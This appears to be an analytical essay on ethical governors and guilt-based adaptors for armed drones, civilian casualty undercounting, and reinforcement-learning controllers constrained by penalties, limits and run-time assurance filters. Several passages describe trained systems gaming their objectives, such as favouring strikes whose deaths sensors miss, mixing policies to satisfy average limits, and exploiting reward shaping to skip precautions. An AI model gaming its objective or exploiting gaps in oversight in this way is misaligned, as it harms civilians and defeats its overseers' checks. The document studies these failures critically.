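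Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist, said that nobody checked the predicted deaths against the actual ones. When he worked on targeting for the Iraq war in 2003, his team used old census figures. If strikes with a predicted toll of zero in fact kill three people on average, a cut-off of zero predicted deaths would still allow those strikes.

A Pentagon spokesman answered that it is generally impractical to measure how well one estimation tool reduces civilian casualties, because so many factors affect them. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, disagreed and said that predicted and actual harm do differ. Lewis has the better case, because comparing each prediction with what investigators later find is much easier than isolating one tool's effect on all casualties. A governor needs the same comparison, because its table is no more accurate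 than the estimates that go into it.

Another problem with cut-offs and the necessity table is that they limit the civilian harm from each strike but not the total. A drone that carries out 20 strikes, each with one expected civilian death, stays within a limit of one per strike, but the expected total is 20 deaths. The casualty limits reported from Israel's war in Gaza, which a later section covers, raise the same problem on a larger scale.

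### Putting moral harm on one scale

Another project for the US Army tried to measure harm much more finely than Arkin's four bands. Reed and Jones (2013), in *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making*, describe the "Metric of Evil", a program meant to help commanders compare two courses of action. Users estimate up to 27 consequences of each one, such as the number of non-combatants killed, essential facilities destroyed and treaties violated. The program then calculates

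`E = Σ (nᵢ^D × mᵢ^F × wᵢ)`

Here *nᵢ* is the amount of consequence *i*, *wᵢ* is its weight, and *mᵢ* reflects whether the attacker intended it or only foresaw it. *F* adjusts how much intention matters, and *D* adjusts how much each additional unit of harm adds.

The researchers asked 35 people to judge which side had acted worse in four cases from historical conflicts. Twenty came from the Army, and the rest were religious professionals or academics. The researchers then adjusted the program's weights until it agreed with the participants as often as possible. The best version put 90% of the weight on non-combatant deaths and none on breaches of laws or treaties. The participants may still have cared about the law, because with so few cases, the death toll alone may have been enough to predict most of their answers.

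The best value of *D* was 0.5, so the score grows with the square root of the number killed. One strike that kills 100 civilians counts ten times as much as a strike that kills one. Ten strikes that kill ten civilians each also kill 100, but together they count about 32 times as much as a strike that kills one. A system that minimised this score would therefore choose the one large strike over the ten smaller ones. The formula can be dangerous as an objective for future strikes even if it fits opinions about past wars.

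Reed and Jones list several limitations, including that the program only ranks actions, so it still identifies one option as less evil when both are unlawful. It gives no reasons, so a commander cannot check how it reached its answer. Its developers did not consider it suitable for practical use. It also could not assess proportionality, because the 27 consequences do not include military advantage, which the law requires to be weighed against the harm.

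Adding military advantage to the formula would not satisfy everyone, because many people deny that proportionality is a calculation. There is no common unit for a child's life and a destroyed convoy. Gersten thought that setting cut-offs was an attempt to quantify a moral dilemma that commanders must judge in the confusion of war. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) surveyed the field and concluded that no known ethical governor could work out whether a response was proportional. Language models can now discuss the question, but the tests described earlier do not show that they can answer it reliably for a real strike.

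Commanders compare lives with military advantage whenever they approve a strike that is likely to kill civilians. Expressing that comparison as a number lets a lawyer or a court see it and challenge it. It can also keep two commanders from treating similar cases very differently.

The stronger reason for doubt is that operators set the necessity level before the flight, and a target's value can change after that. A convoy carrying shells to guns that are bombarding a town is an important target in the morning, but striking it may offer almost no advantage if the gun crews surrender at noon. The governor would treat the convoy the same way before and after the surrender.

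It is therefore safer to use a table like Arkin's to set a limit on harm than to decide whether to strike. The software would block a strike if the expected harm exceeded the limit, and otherwise leave the decision to a person. Without a radio link, no person can make that decision, so the drone's limit on expected civilian deaths should be zero or very close to it.

### A check at the end or limits inside the controller

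Arkin's group put no limits in its simulated controller so that the governor would have something to block. The group expected a fielded drone to have limits in its controller as well as a governor, and ethical behavioural control is meant to provide those limits.

A separate check is easier to inspect and can stop a bad proposal whatever caused it. Engineers use the same idea in run-time assurance, where a simple monitor overrides a complex controller at a safety limit.

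But a check at the end can only rule out options that the controller has left. Suppose a drone has used all its small missiles on unimportant targets and then finds a launcher beside a school. The governor can only block a strike with the large bomb that remains. A controller with built-in limits might have saved a small missile. However, engineers have to revise and test built-in limits whenever they change the controller, and if the controller is a trained network, there may be no separate rule for a lawyer to read.

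Some late checks can do more than block a strike. Nallur describes an experiment in which Vanderelst and Winfield added a layer to a small humanoid robot. Every few seconds, the layer simulated the robot's planned action. If it predicted harm to a person, it interrupted the plan and gave the robot a new goal. A drone with a similar layer might circle until the taxi left. However, Nallur warns that one small coding error could reverse the robot's priorities. This makes a layer that can set goals riskier than one that can only block strikes, because a fault could make the drone dangerous rather than just useless.

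Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, objects to checking a lethal action only after the weapon has generated it. He calls the governor a "bottleneck" that slows the weapon when speed matters, and fears it could become a "functionality choke" that stops many legitimate attacks. He would have the weapon verify a target against the law and its orders before generating any lethal action.

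Arkin's group chose the bottleneck deliberately, to force a second check before the weapon fires. The calculation should take little time. With three weapons, 1,000 release points and 50 rules, the software has 150,000 simple conditions to test, which an ordinary processor can do in well under a second. The long delays come from taking another look at an uncertain target, waiting for a bus to pass or consulting an operator. The law requires these precautions when they are feasible, and moving the check earlier would not shorten them. Musandu's own design also causes delays, because if two of its rules give conflicting answers, the weapon holds its action until it has assessed the target again.

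His argument about blocked attacks is stronger, since gaps in the orders would make the drone pass up lawful targets. But he does not measure how often this would happen, and the remedy is to write better orders. The number of strikes the governor blocks is a poor measure of how well it works. If it blocks 30 in a month, a commander may see 30 lost targets, but lawyers who review the recordings might find that 25 of those strikes would have been unlawful. They might instead find that 25 would have been lawful and that the radius around a landmark is too wide.

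## Restricting the drone after unexpected harm

The governor approves a strike based on a forecast of the harm it will cause. If the actual harm is greater, the ethical adaptor raises a number called "guilt" and begins to withdraw the drone's weapons.

*An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) presented the first prototype. In this design, guilt is a control variable, a stored number that determines what the drone may do. Arkin and colleagues say in a footnote that the robot does not feel guilt as a person might. They chose guilt over shame because people feel guilt about a particular act, whereas shame concerns the whole person. Guilt can also lead people to act better next time. In Arkin's survey, 49% of respondents thought guilt would be beneficial in a military robot.

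### How a bad strike costs the drone its weapons

After firing, the drone makes a damage assessment from its own sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence it can get. It estimates non-combatant casualties, friendly casualties and damage to civilian buildings. For each kind of harm *i*, the adaptor tests whether

*dᵢ − d̂ᵢ > tᵢ*

Here *dᵢ* is the harm observed, *d̂ᵢ* is the harm forecast, and *tᵢ* is the error the designers tolerate. If they set the tolerance for non-combatant casualties at zero, a single casualty beyond the forecast raises the guilt value. Criticism from operators or other friendly personnel can also raise it.

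The designers group the weapons into classes of similar destructive power and give each class a guilt threshold, with the lowest threshold for the most destructive class. When the running total of guilt passes a threshold, the drone can no longer use that class. At the maximum total, it loses every weapon but can keep flying as a scout. The total never falls during a mission, so later strikes that cause no unexpected harm do not restore a weapon. The restrictions remain until people review the mission, unless an operator overrides the adaptor.

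### A formula from psychology

Arkin's group took the formula from two psychologists, Smits and De Boeck, who modelled the probability *P* that a person feels guilty in a given situation:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a*(*β* − *θ*)

In this model, *β* is the situation's power to induce guilt, *θ* is the person's guilt threshold, and *a* is a weight for the situation. If *β* equals *θ*, the person has a 50% chance of feeling guilty. If *a* is 1 and *β* is two units above *θ*, the chance is 88%.

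The adaptor keeps the right-hand side but uses it to calculate an amount of guilt instead of a probability:

guilt = *a*(*β* − *θ*)

An operator or designer sets *θ* for each robot at the start of the mission. The scaling factor *a* lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the mission's military necessity rises. In the prototype it is 1 for low necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. The software calculates *β* by multiplying each kind of harm by a weight and adding the results to a term for criticism from operators.

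| Kind of harm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite |
| Non-combatant casualties | 1 |
| Non-combatant casualties beyond what the target's military necessity allows | 50 |
| Structural damage beyond what the target's military necessity allows | 25 |

One friendly casualty therefore disarms the drone completely, while a civilian death within the allowance adds at most one point. A force may reasonably treat an attack on its own soldiers as a sign of serious malfunction, but killing a civilian nobody expected to be there can be an equally serious sign.

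The psychologists' model also includes whether people feel responsible and whether they think they have broken a norm, but the adaptor's four kinds of harm include nothing similar. Suppose the governor predicts three enemy deaths and no civilian ones, and the drone kills three soldiers who are trying to surrender. The guilt value rises only if a person notices and criticises the strike, or if the damage assessment classifies the men as non-combatants.

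Arkin's group says it chose the figures arbitrarily and calls them "illustrative placeholders", so the number 50 matters less than the kind of event the formula responds to. The group's own example shows what kind of event that is.

### Two deaths and a damaged building

In the simulated scenario, an unmanned helicopter patrols between two kill zones with guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. It bombs an enemy unit in the first zone after predicting no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then find two dead non-combatants, and the drone itself sees a badly damaged civilian building. Necessity is medium and the maximum guilt is 100, so the calculation is

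0.75 × [(0 × ∞) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 0.75 × 77 = 57.75

This raises the guilt value past the threshold at which the adaptor disables bombs, so the drone has to use Hellfire missiles in the second zone. It again kills more non-combatants than predicted. The guilt value reaches its maximum, and the adaptor disables all of the drone's weapons.

The calculation does not quite follow the definitions. It leaves out *θ*, which is the same as setting it to zero. With *θ* at 20, the strike would add 42.75. It also counts the two deaths as one unit of excess, because the group treats the step from no predicted harm to low actual harm as a single magnitude. If each death counted separately, as the written definition suggests, the strike would add 95.25, which is nearly enough on its own to disarm the drone.

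The word "excess" creates a larger ambiguity. The definition refers to casualties beyond those the target's necessity allows, but the example uses casualties beyond the forecast. Under the governor's table, every necessity level except the lowest allows low harm. Both the deaths and the building damage could fall within that limit, and the strike would add only 1.5 for the two deaths. An engineer who reads the definition literally could therefore build an adaptor that barely reacts to the published case.

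The group treats zero times infinity as zero in the term for friendly casualties, but standard computer arithmetic returns "not a number", and testing whether that exceeds a threshold returns false. If a programmer copied the formula without handling this case separately, the drone might never lose a weapon.

### What raises the number

Small changes to the example show what the adaptor reacts to.

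| Change to the published case | Calculation | Guilt added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 × 77 | 57.75 |
| Low necessity | 1 × 77 | 77 |
| High necessity | 0.5 × 77 | 38.5 |
| Governor forecast and allowed the same deaths and damage | 0.75 × 2 | 1.5, or 0 |
| Nobody finds the dead, but the drone sees the building | 0.75 × 25 | 18.75 |
| Nobody detects any of the harm | 0.75 × 0 | 0 |

The fourth case has two answers because the formula adds a little guilt for every civilian death, but the adaptor uses it only after harm exceeds the forecast. Even if the adaptor always used the formula, 20 deaths that the governor had forecast and allowed would add 15 to the guilt value, while one unexpected death would add 38.25.

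The variable therefore mainly measures unexpected harm, and only when somebody detects it. In the published case, the deaths contribute two of the 77 points before scaling, and forecast errors contribute the other 75. That suits a device meant to catch bad forecasts, but the adaptor is a poor limit on total harm, because a drone that accurately predicts many civilian deaths keeps all its weapons.

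The scaling for necessity is harder to defend. According to the group's table, the "response to excessive battlefield carnage begins to decrease" as a mission becomes more important. Two strikes like the published one, with four deaths in total, would disarm the drone at low or medium necessity, but at high necessity it would take three strikes and six deaths.

It would be better to let necessity affect how much forecast harm the governor accepts, but not the response to forecasting errors. Disarming a drone that is protecting a town from bombardment could lead to more deaths than its errors do, but software that overlooks two people near a target is no more reliable when the mission is important. The governor has also already allowed more civilian harm because the target is important, so the same importance loosens the limits twice.

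The running total also covers only one drone. Suppose 50 drones with the same forecasting software each carry out one strike like the published case. Together they kill 100 civilians, and each drone loses its bombs but keeps its missiles and gun. If the drones could communicate, a shared total would disarm the whole fleet after the second strike. When the drone is itself the munition, like the one that hit Zaporizhzhia, the adaptor has nothing left to withdraw after the first strike, so only a shared total could have any effect.

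### Deaths the assessment misses

In the published scenario, soldiers who happened to be nearby reported the two bodies, which the drone had not found. Many air strikes have no friendly troops close enough to do that, so for those strikes the adaptor would depend on what someone can see from above.

Larry Lewis, the analyst who told Defense Daily that predicted and actual harm differ, studied why American casualty figures for drone strikes are lower than those of non-governmental organisations. According to Duck of Minerva (2014), he found that civilians are hard to tell from irregular fighters, that forces misidentify people as a result, and that the United States assesses damage from the air rather than the ground. The first two problems affect the adaptor as much as the third. If the drone mistakes a farmer for a fighter before it fires, its assessment may record one dead fighter, which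 would match its prediction.

The reporters Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited nearly 150 bombing sites in northern Iraq between April 2016 and June 2017 to investigate coalition strikes (Common Dreams, 2017). About one in five of the 103 strikes in their main sample had killed a civilian. The coalition's own data showed civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or one in 157 (Democracy Now!, 2017). The reporters' rate was 31 times as high.

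That ratio does not prove that the coalition missed 30 of every 31 harmful strikes, because the two figures cover different areas. The reporters' sample included the centre of a town, Qayyarah, where bombs are more likely to kill civilians than in open country, while the coalition's figure covers all of Iraq. Khan gave the military the coordinates and date ranges of all 103 strikes, and she said in PBS's *Report finds disparities in civilian deaths from U.S.-led ISIS bombing campaign* that it denied carrying out several of them.

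The gap is still large in a more local comparison. Khan told Airwars that the 103 strikes had killed 75 civilians. The coalition had listed around 450 strikes near Qayyarah, but she found only two reports of civilian deaths there that it had acknowledged. It later changed one of those to an injury.

Khan then sued the Pentagon for its internal assessments. *"Mistakes" in War* (2024), an article she co-wrote, analyses more than 1,300 of them, covering strikes in Iraq and Syria from September 2014 to January 2018. The military had judged just over 200 allegations credible, meaning the strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. Reporters for The New York Times visited the sites of 60 of these incidents and about three dozen others. Where they could find the exact place and interview witnesses, they inspected the wreckage and checked deaths against certificates, identity papers and hospital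 records.

| Finding | Military's credible cases | Sites the reporters visited |
|---|---|---|
| Strike killed or injured children | 27% | 62% |
| Failure to detect civilians played a part | About 20% | 37% |
| Misidentification played a part | 4% | 17% |

The reporters visited a small group of sites that may not be typical, which could explain part of each gap. But even in the middle column's cases, where the military had already accepted that civilians were harmed, its records often seem to have omitted who the victims were and why the strike went wrong.

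Other comparisons also found fewer deaths in official counts than in reports from the ground. In the 2017 battle for Raqqa, in Syria, the Pentagon accepted that American air and artillery strikes had probably killed 178 civilians, while outside groups, often with people in the city, identified 744. These figures come from an account by RAND, an American research organisation, republished in Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently's *Civilian Casualties*. After a 2017 operation in Kunduz province, Afghanistan, the United States found no evidence of civilian casualties, but the UN reported ten and local sources as many as 55, according to Small Wars Journal.

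In another Afghan case, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *11 strikes, 117 people dead, 70 children killed* (2020) matched photographs of a destroyed house with satellite images and identified an American guidance kit from a fragment of its tail fin. Shortly after the strike, the military had said that it had reviewed operational material and found "no connections" between its actions and the claims. Human Rights Watch criticised American and Afghan investigators for being unwilling to interview witnesses or gather evidence on site.

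None of these studies tested the adaptor, and a future drone might have better sensors. But the official figures probably overstate how well a drone working alone could detect harm. Outsiders prompted much of the counting, and Airwars submitted the allegations behind most of the assessments in Khan's files. A drone would have only what it first observed and any reports that reached it during the mission.

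The adaptor takes longer to disarm the drone when the assessment misses harmful strikes. At medium necessity, it disarms the drone after two detected strikes like the published one. If the assessment detects every harmful strike, that happens after four deaths. If it detects one in four, about the share of the Raqqa deaths that the Pentagon acknowledged, disarming takes eight strikes and 16 deaths on average.

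The information may also arrive far too late. On 21 September 2015, a coalition strike on two homes in Mosul killed four members of one family. A New York Times story by a relative helped prompt the military's assessment, which is dated February 2017, about 17 months after the strike. Investigators had no video to review because an equipment fault had prevented recording. An adaptor would have registered none of this harm during the mission.

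### When the assessment repeats the first mistake

A drone that checks its own strike may interpret the result using the same beliefs that led it to fire. In a case from Khan's files, an American task force near Raqqa was looking for an explosives factory. It took white bags in a walled compound for ammonium nitrate and struck a truck that drove out. The operators thought they saw secondary explosions, which seemed to confirm that the truck carried explosives. This led to approval to strike three buildings in the compound.

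Reviewers later found no ammonium nitrate and no secondary explosions. The blast had reflected off a nearby building, and the site was more likely a cotton gin. The damage assessment contributed to more strikes, and an adaptor that accepted the operators' initial assessment would have left every weapon available.

The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 went wrong in a similar way. Operators watched a car for about eight hours and decided that it threatened the airport. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of CENTCOM, said they had set the Hellfire to explode inside the car to protect bystanders. The strike killed ten civilians. The military celebrated the strike in its first statement. After local journalists and activists shared footage of the victims, it issued a second statement, which mentioned secondary explosions that suggested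 there had been explosives on the ground (The Intercept, 2021).

The official fact sheet, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in AFG* (2021), concludes that neither the car nor its driver posed any risk to American forces and that the assessment of who was in the target area was wrong. It lists confirmation bias among the causes but finds no violation of law. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, notes that the Air Force's inspector general also blamed a lack of high-resolution video. Better cameras would help the adaptor, but the software would still need to check whether the person killed was really an enemy.

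A separate program, or a person who had not seen the original identification, could make the damage assessment. The drone could also treat missing information as a reason for caution. If smoke or distance keeps it from inspecting a strike site, it could lose access to its heavy weapons until somebody has inspected the site. Arkin's adaptor adds no restrictions when no damage is observed, so it treats a strike nobody could inspect the same as a harmless one.

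### Fewer weapons and more harm

Arkin and colleagues defend the adaptor by arguing that uncertain or inaccurate results can only make the drone less destructive. They think the ability to "throw down one's arms" after unexpected events is better than having no such mechanism. This is largely right for a single drone, because an error in the guilt value can leave a weapon on when it should be off, but cannot give the drone a weapon it did not already have.

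A May 2009 battle in Afghanistan's Farah province shows how withdrawing a heavy weapon might help. An American B-1 bomber dropped 2,000-pound bombs at night, near the end of more than eight hours of fighting. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that the military inquiry found the ground troops were no longer in immediate danger of being overrun and probably should have disengaged. An official said the inquiry also called a 2,000-pound bomb overkill. The inquiry put civilian casualties at 26 or more, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, while Afghan authorities counted more than 100 dead.

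An aircraft that had already lost the use of its largest bombs could not have made those last strikes. But to trigger that restriction, someone would have had to notice unexpected harm earlier in the battle, and darkness made it harder to see whether civilians were there. A direct limit on bomb size near houses would have applied whether or not anyone noticed the harm.

Losing a heavy weapon can also increase total harm if the drone then attacks more often. Suppose a weapon has a chance *p* of destroying the target and kills an average of *h* civilians per shot. If the drone keeps firing until it succeeds and the odds do not change, it kills an average of *h/p* civilians per target.

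In the governor's invented figures, a bomb has a 90% chance of success and kills one civilian on average, which works out to 1.11 civilian deaths per target. Each burst from the chain gun has a 2% chance of success, so the gun would do better only if it killed fewer than about one civilian per 45 bursts. It may well be that safe in open country, but perhaps not in a crowded street. If each burst does only the harm forecast for it, the guilt value stays at zero while the deaths accumulate.

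The drone's commander can also replace a weapon the adaptor has withdrawn by sending a second drone with no record of unexpected harm or calling in artillery, so disarming the first drone may not make the force less destructive. If that drone was protecting soldiers or a village under attack, people may die because it can no longer fire. The adaptor's scaling for necessity makes such deaths less likely on important missions, but only by tolerating more errors.

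A smaller weapon also does not correct a mistaken identification. The Kabul missile was already relatively small and set to limit the blast, and the people it killed were in and around the car the operators meant to hit.

False reports are another problem. Lewis's study for the American research organisation CNA (2014) describes a Taliban bomb that went off too early in an Afghan city. The Taliban blamed an allied air strike, and local people still believed this a year later. If the adaptor accepted every such claim, an enemy could disarm drones by inventing casualties. Arkin's design reduces this risk by accepting criticism only from operators and other friendly personnel, but that also excludes the witnesses who corrected the record in Mosul and Kabul.

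If the adaptor acts on a false report, the force loses a weapon for one mission, but if it fails to act on a true one, the weapon stays in use. If a credible claim comes from outside, it would be reasonable to suspend the heaviest weapons until someone investigates. A force under attack might be unable to wait, in which case a person who knows about the claim should decide whether to continue.

### Learning from the strike

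Arkin writes in *Moral Emotions for Robots* that the adaptor should make the event that caused the guilt less likely to happen again. Removing the drone's bombs prevents it from bombing again on that mission, but does not change the software that predicted no civilian deaths. In the published scenario, that software gets the next strike wrong too.

The group planned, but had not built, a review that could add new prohibitions after each mission. It also suggested setting the adaptor's numbers through simulation or through reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts itself to earn a higher score. Reinforcement learning would create a new problem if the score depended on the same incomplete count of deaths.

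The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* uses "machine guilt" to mean an internal state that prompts a robot to revise the representations behind its mistake. In the published case, the drone could raise its casualty forecast for bombs dropped near houses. It could still use bombs on targets in the open, and the correction could go to every other drone with the same software. But a program that revises its own criteria for who counts as a civilian could also revise them wrongly, so people should test a revision before any armed drone uses it.

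Experience with human forces suggests that this kind of learning matters more than a general instruction to be careful. According to CNA's study, commanders in Afghanistan issued directives in 2007 and 2008 to reduce civilian casualties, with negligible effect. Lewis thinks they failed because they stated an aim without addressing what caused the casualties. A 2009 version was similar but worked better because commanders stressed it heavily. The biggest improvement followed in 2010, when a revised directive included lessons from past incidents.

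The evidence comes from changes over time in a war, so other developments may have contributed. It still favours finding the cause of an error over reacting only to its size. The adaptor's single number, a guilt level of 57.75, does not show whether the two people were hidden indoors, the bomb missed, or the drone mistook them for soldiers. Each of these causes would need a different correction.

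Engineers would therefore have to keep the forecast, the video and the later findings together for each strike. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) found that American records were poorly suited to this. Each command kept its data on separate spreadsheets. In one case, officials reviewing an incident could not open the damage assessment because it was on a classified network. In another, the military had replaced the system that stored the strike video, and an official had to fly to another country to watch it.

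## Adding the rules to a system trained to maximise a score

The controller in Arkin's tests had fixed behaviours, so it kept proposing attacks no matter how often the governor suppressed them. Engineers can now train a controller with reinforcement learning instead. The program tries actions in a simulator and, over a very large number of attempts, adjusts itself to earn more points.

If a fixed controller proposes a harmful strike that the rules don't cover, it does so by chance. Training can make such strikes common because it reinforces whatever earns points. Engineers call it specification gaming when a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. The system doesn't have to intend to cheat. If the simulator awards points for destroying a truck and subtracts none for killing the people behind it, the program will learn to fire.

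### A penalty, a limit or a filter

Designers can join values to a trained system's objective in three main ways.

- A penalty subtracts points for harm, so the program trades harm against success.
- A limit restricts training to behaviour whose average harm stays below a fixed amount. Engineers call this constrained reinforcement learning.
- A filter sits outside the trained program and removes or replaces forbidden actions.

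The simplest way to add a rule is to penalise breaking it. Greco (2026), in a thesis on simulated air combat, uses a reward in which an aircraft loses 500 points for leaving a permitted band of altitudes and gains 500 for reaching its goal. The full reward has other terms, but these two show the weakness of the method. If a fast route reached the goal 80% of the time and broke the altitude limit the other 20%, it would score 300 points on average. A slower route that never broke the limit but ran out of time on half its attempts would score 250, so training would favour the fast route.

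Setting a limit on harm keeps it separate from the score. The program maximises the expected score *E[U]* subject to *E[H] ≤ d*, where *H* is the harm done on a mission and *d* is the most the designer will accept on average. A common method starts with a penalty of *λ* points per unit of harm, then raises it during training while average harm is above *d* and lowers it while average harm is below. The designer therefore chooses *d*, and training finds the penalty that keeps average harm within it.

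*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes several forms of filter. Shielding removes unsafe actions before the program chooses, while run-time assurance, which Arkin's governor resembles, checks the action after the program has chosen it.

Such a filter often has to act early. Suppose a drone must stay inside a zone and needs 300 metres to turn around. If the filter acts only when the drone is 100 metres from the boundary, no manoeuvre will keep it inside. Engineers therefore calculate a smaller region from which the drone can always turn back in time. When the program's next action would take the drone out of that region, the filter either hands control to a simple backup controller or makes the smallest correction that keeps it inside.

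If a drone has not yet released its bomb or missile, the safe substitute is to hold fire. A drone that is itself the munition needs somewhere harmless to turn towards, and there may be no such place near its target.

### Two policies for one mission

In reinforcement learning, a policy defines what the program does in each situation. Suppose training has produced two candidate policies for the same mission.

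| | Cautious policy | Hasty policy |
|---|---|---|
| Targets destroyed per mission | 4 | 7 |
| Average civilian deaths per mission | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Score at 10 points a target, no penalty | 40 | 70 |
| Score if each death costs 10 points | 39 | 52 |
| Score if each death costs 20 points | 38 | 34 |
| Average deaths registered if sensors detect a quarter | 0.025 | 0.45 |

The hasty policy destroys three more targets, worth 30 points, and kills 1.7 more civilians. It therefore scores higher unless the penalty for each death is more than 30/1.7, or about 17.6 points. A designer who set the penalty at 15 because it sounded severe would get the hasty policy.

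The points for targets matter just as much. If an engineer doubled them to make the drone more aggressive, the break-even penalty would rise to about 35 points. With the penalty still at 20, training would now favour the hasty policy instead of the cautious one.

A limit of 0.5 deaths per mission rules out using the hasty policy on every mission, however many points each target is worth. But the limit applies to an average, so the program can mix the two policies. If it used the hasty policy on 23.5% of missions and the cautious one on the rest, it would average exactly 0.5 deaths and 4.7 targets. It would score higher than with the cautious policy alone, but on nearly a quarter of its missions the drone would use the policy the designer meant to exclude. The law of war applies to each attack, so an average is the wrong thing to limit unless a separate check covers every strike.

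A filter can provide that check. Suppose the hasty policy makes the same four strikes as the cautious policy, plus three more that average about 0.57 expected deaths each, or 1.7 in total. A filter that blocked any strike with more than 0.3 expected deaths would stop those three and leave the cautious policy's four strikes.

All three methods depend on counting deaths, and the American records from Iraq and Syria suggest that damage assessments miss many of them. If the drone's sensors register only a quarter of the deaths, the hasty policy appears to cause 0.45 per mission, which is below the limit of 0.5. A self-adjusting penalty would then fall to zero, because the measured harm never reaches the limit. A fixed penalty would have to be about 71 points instead of 17.6 to have the same effect. If the filter's forecasts missed the same share, it would forecast 0.14 deaths for each of the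 three dangerous strikes and allow them.

Engineers who knew the detection rate could multiply the registered deaths by four, but the rate is unlikely to be the same everywhere. A third policy might destroy seven targets and kill 1.2 civilians per mission, mostly under roofs, where the sensors register only a tenth of the deaths. They would register 0.12 deaths per mission, and multiplying by four would give 0.48, which is within the limit. A fixed controller would attack such places only as often as it came across them, but training would favour attacking them because the strikes earn points and few of the deaths are registered.

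### Head-on attacks in a simulated dogfight

In August 2020, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, showed what a trained controller can find when the rules don't restrict it. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s in close-range, one-on-one gun fights. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' account, reports that the program from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4 in the final. It then won all five fights against an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger.

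Heron's program turned straight towards its opponent, fired head-on and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. According to the Center for Public Integrity, human pilots in training are not normally allowed to face off directly or come within 500 feet of each other. The rule prevents accidents and also makes sense in combat, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the wreckage. DeMay and colleagues call the program's accurate forward gun attacks key to its success.

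Heron broke no contest rules, and a military might accept the risk of a collision if nobody were on board its aircraft. But DARPA wanted pilots to trust these programs enough to fly alongside them, and a tactic that depends on near misses would not build that trust. The contest's scoring gave little reason to avoid the tactic. Heron's program recorded 213 kills and 16 losses against other programs. If each of those 229 fights had carried a 2% risk of a fatal collision, the program would have lost about five more aircraft and still finished far ahead. Air forces could not accept that risk in training flights with people on board.

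The 5–0 result against the human pilot is also weaker evidence of skill than it appears. The programs had perfect information about the state of the fight, which DeMay and colleagues list among the unrealistic features. Banger used tactics close to normal F-16 practice, which pilots learn under rules the simulator did not impose. He lasted longest in the fifth fight, after he switched to aggressive evasive manoeuvres. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) quotes the programme's manager, who praised the software but called the setting a "limited environment".

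DeMay and colleagues also warn that reward shaping often rewards behaviour nobody intended. Designers who use it add points for intermediate steps, because a program learns slowly if it receives a score only at the end of a fight. DeMay's team reduced the need for extra points by first training the best of its practice opponents on easier versions of the fight. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat*, used reward shaping to build expert knowledge into Lockheed Martin's program, which came second. The two finalists also differed in other ways, so the result doesn't show which method is better.

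The same technique could do more damage in a strike drone. A designer might add two points for every minute the drone saves before an attack, just to speed up training. The program would then earn points for skipping a second look at the target, a precaution the law may require.

### Safety rules on a real aircraft

DARPA next put trained programs into the X-62A, an F-16 modified for flight tests. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the programs first controlled the aircraft in December 2022. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights up to September 2023, when the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

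*First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that nothing in the simulations stopped a program from overloading the airframe, so the team added limits before the live flights. Shield AI, a defence company that bought Heron in 2021 and took part in the tests, describes other rules in *Autonomy for the World*. The aircraft had to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from any other aircraft, or the crews would stop the exercise.

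Some of the protection came from outside the trained program. The X-62A has a "safety trip system", and pilots on board could switch the program off. An official quoted by AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, said the trip system allowed the team to revise a program and fly it again within hours. A filter makes this possible because engineers do not have to prove each new version safe before it takes off.

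The team made other changes inside the training. Pilots on early flights found the program too aggressive when it closed in for a gun shot. This resembles Heron's behaviour in 2020. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that tied the program's closing speed to its distance from the other aircraft, and engineers added it to the training. Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately, but gives no figures.

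The official record is good. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour and that the safety pilots never used their switch during the dogfights. At that speed, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in just over a second. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the program followed all the training rules.

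These accounts come from the organisations that ran the tests or repeat what they announced. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that officials would not disclose who won the dogfights, so outsiders cannot tell how much the rules reduced performance. The 21 flights are also a small sample. If they were independent and none produced a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 13% per flight at the 95% confidence level. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the testing, so the flights did not all test the same system.

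The tests show that a trained program can fly hard manoeuvres within limits that instruments can measure, such as altitude and distance. They did not require the software to judge whether anyone was a lawful target.

### Whether trained programs come to rely on the filter

A program trained with a filter always switched on may never learn to stay within the limits by itself. Hamilton and colleagues tested this in the 2022 study, which the Air Force Research Laboratory helped to fund. They trained 880 programs, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, training method and filter. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to dock a simulated spacecraft in two or three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the filter enforced a speed limit that fell as the craft approached, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres. They then tested each program 100 times with and without the filter.

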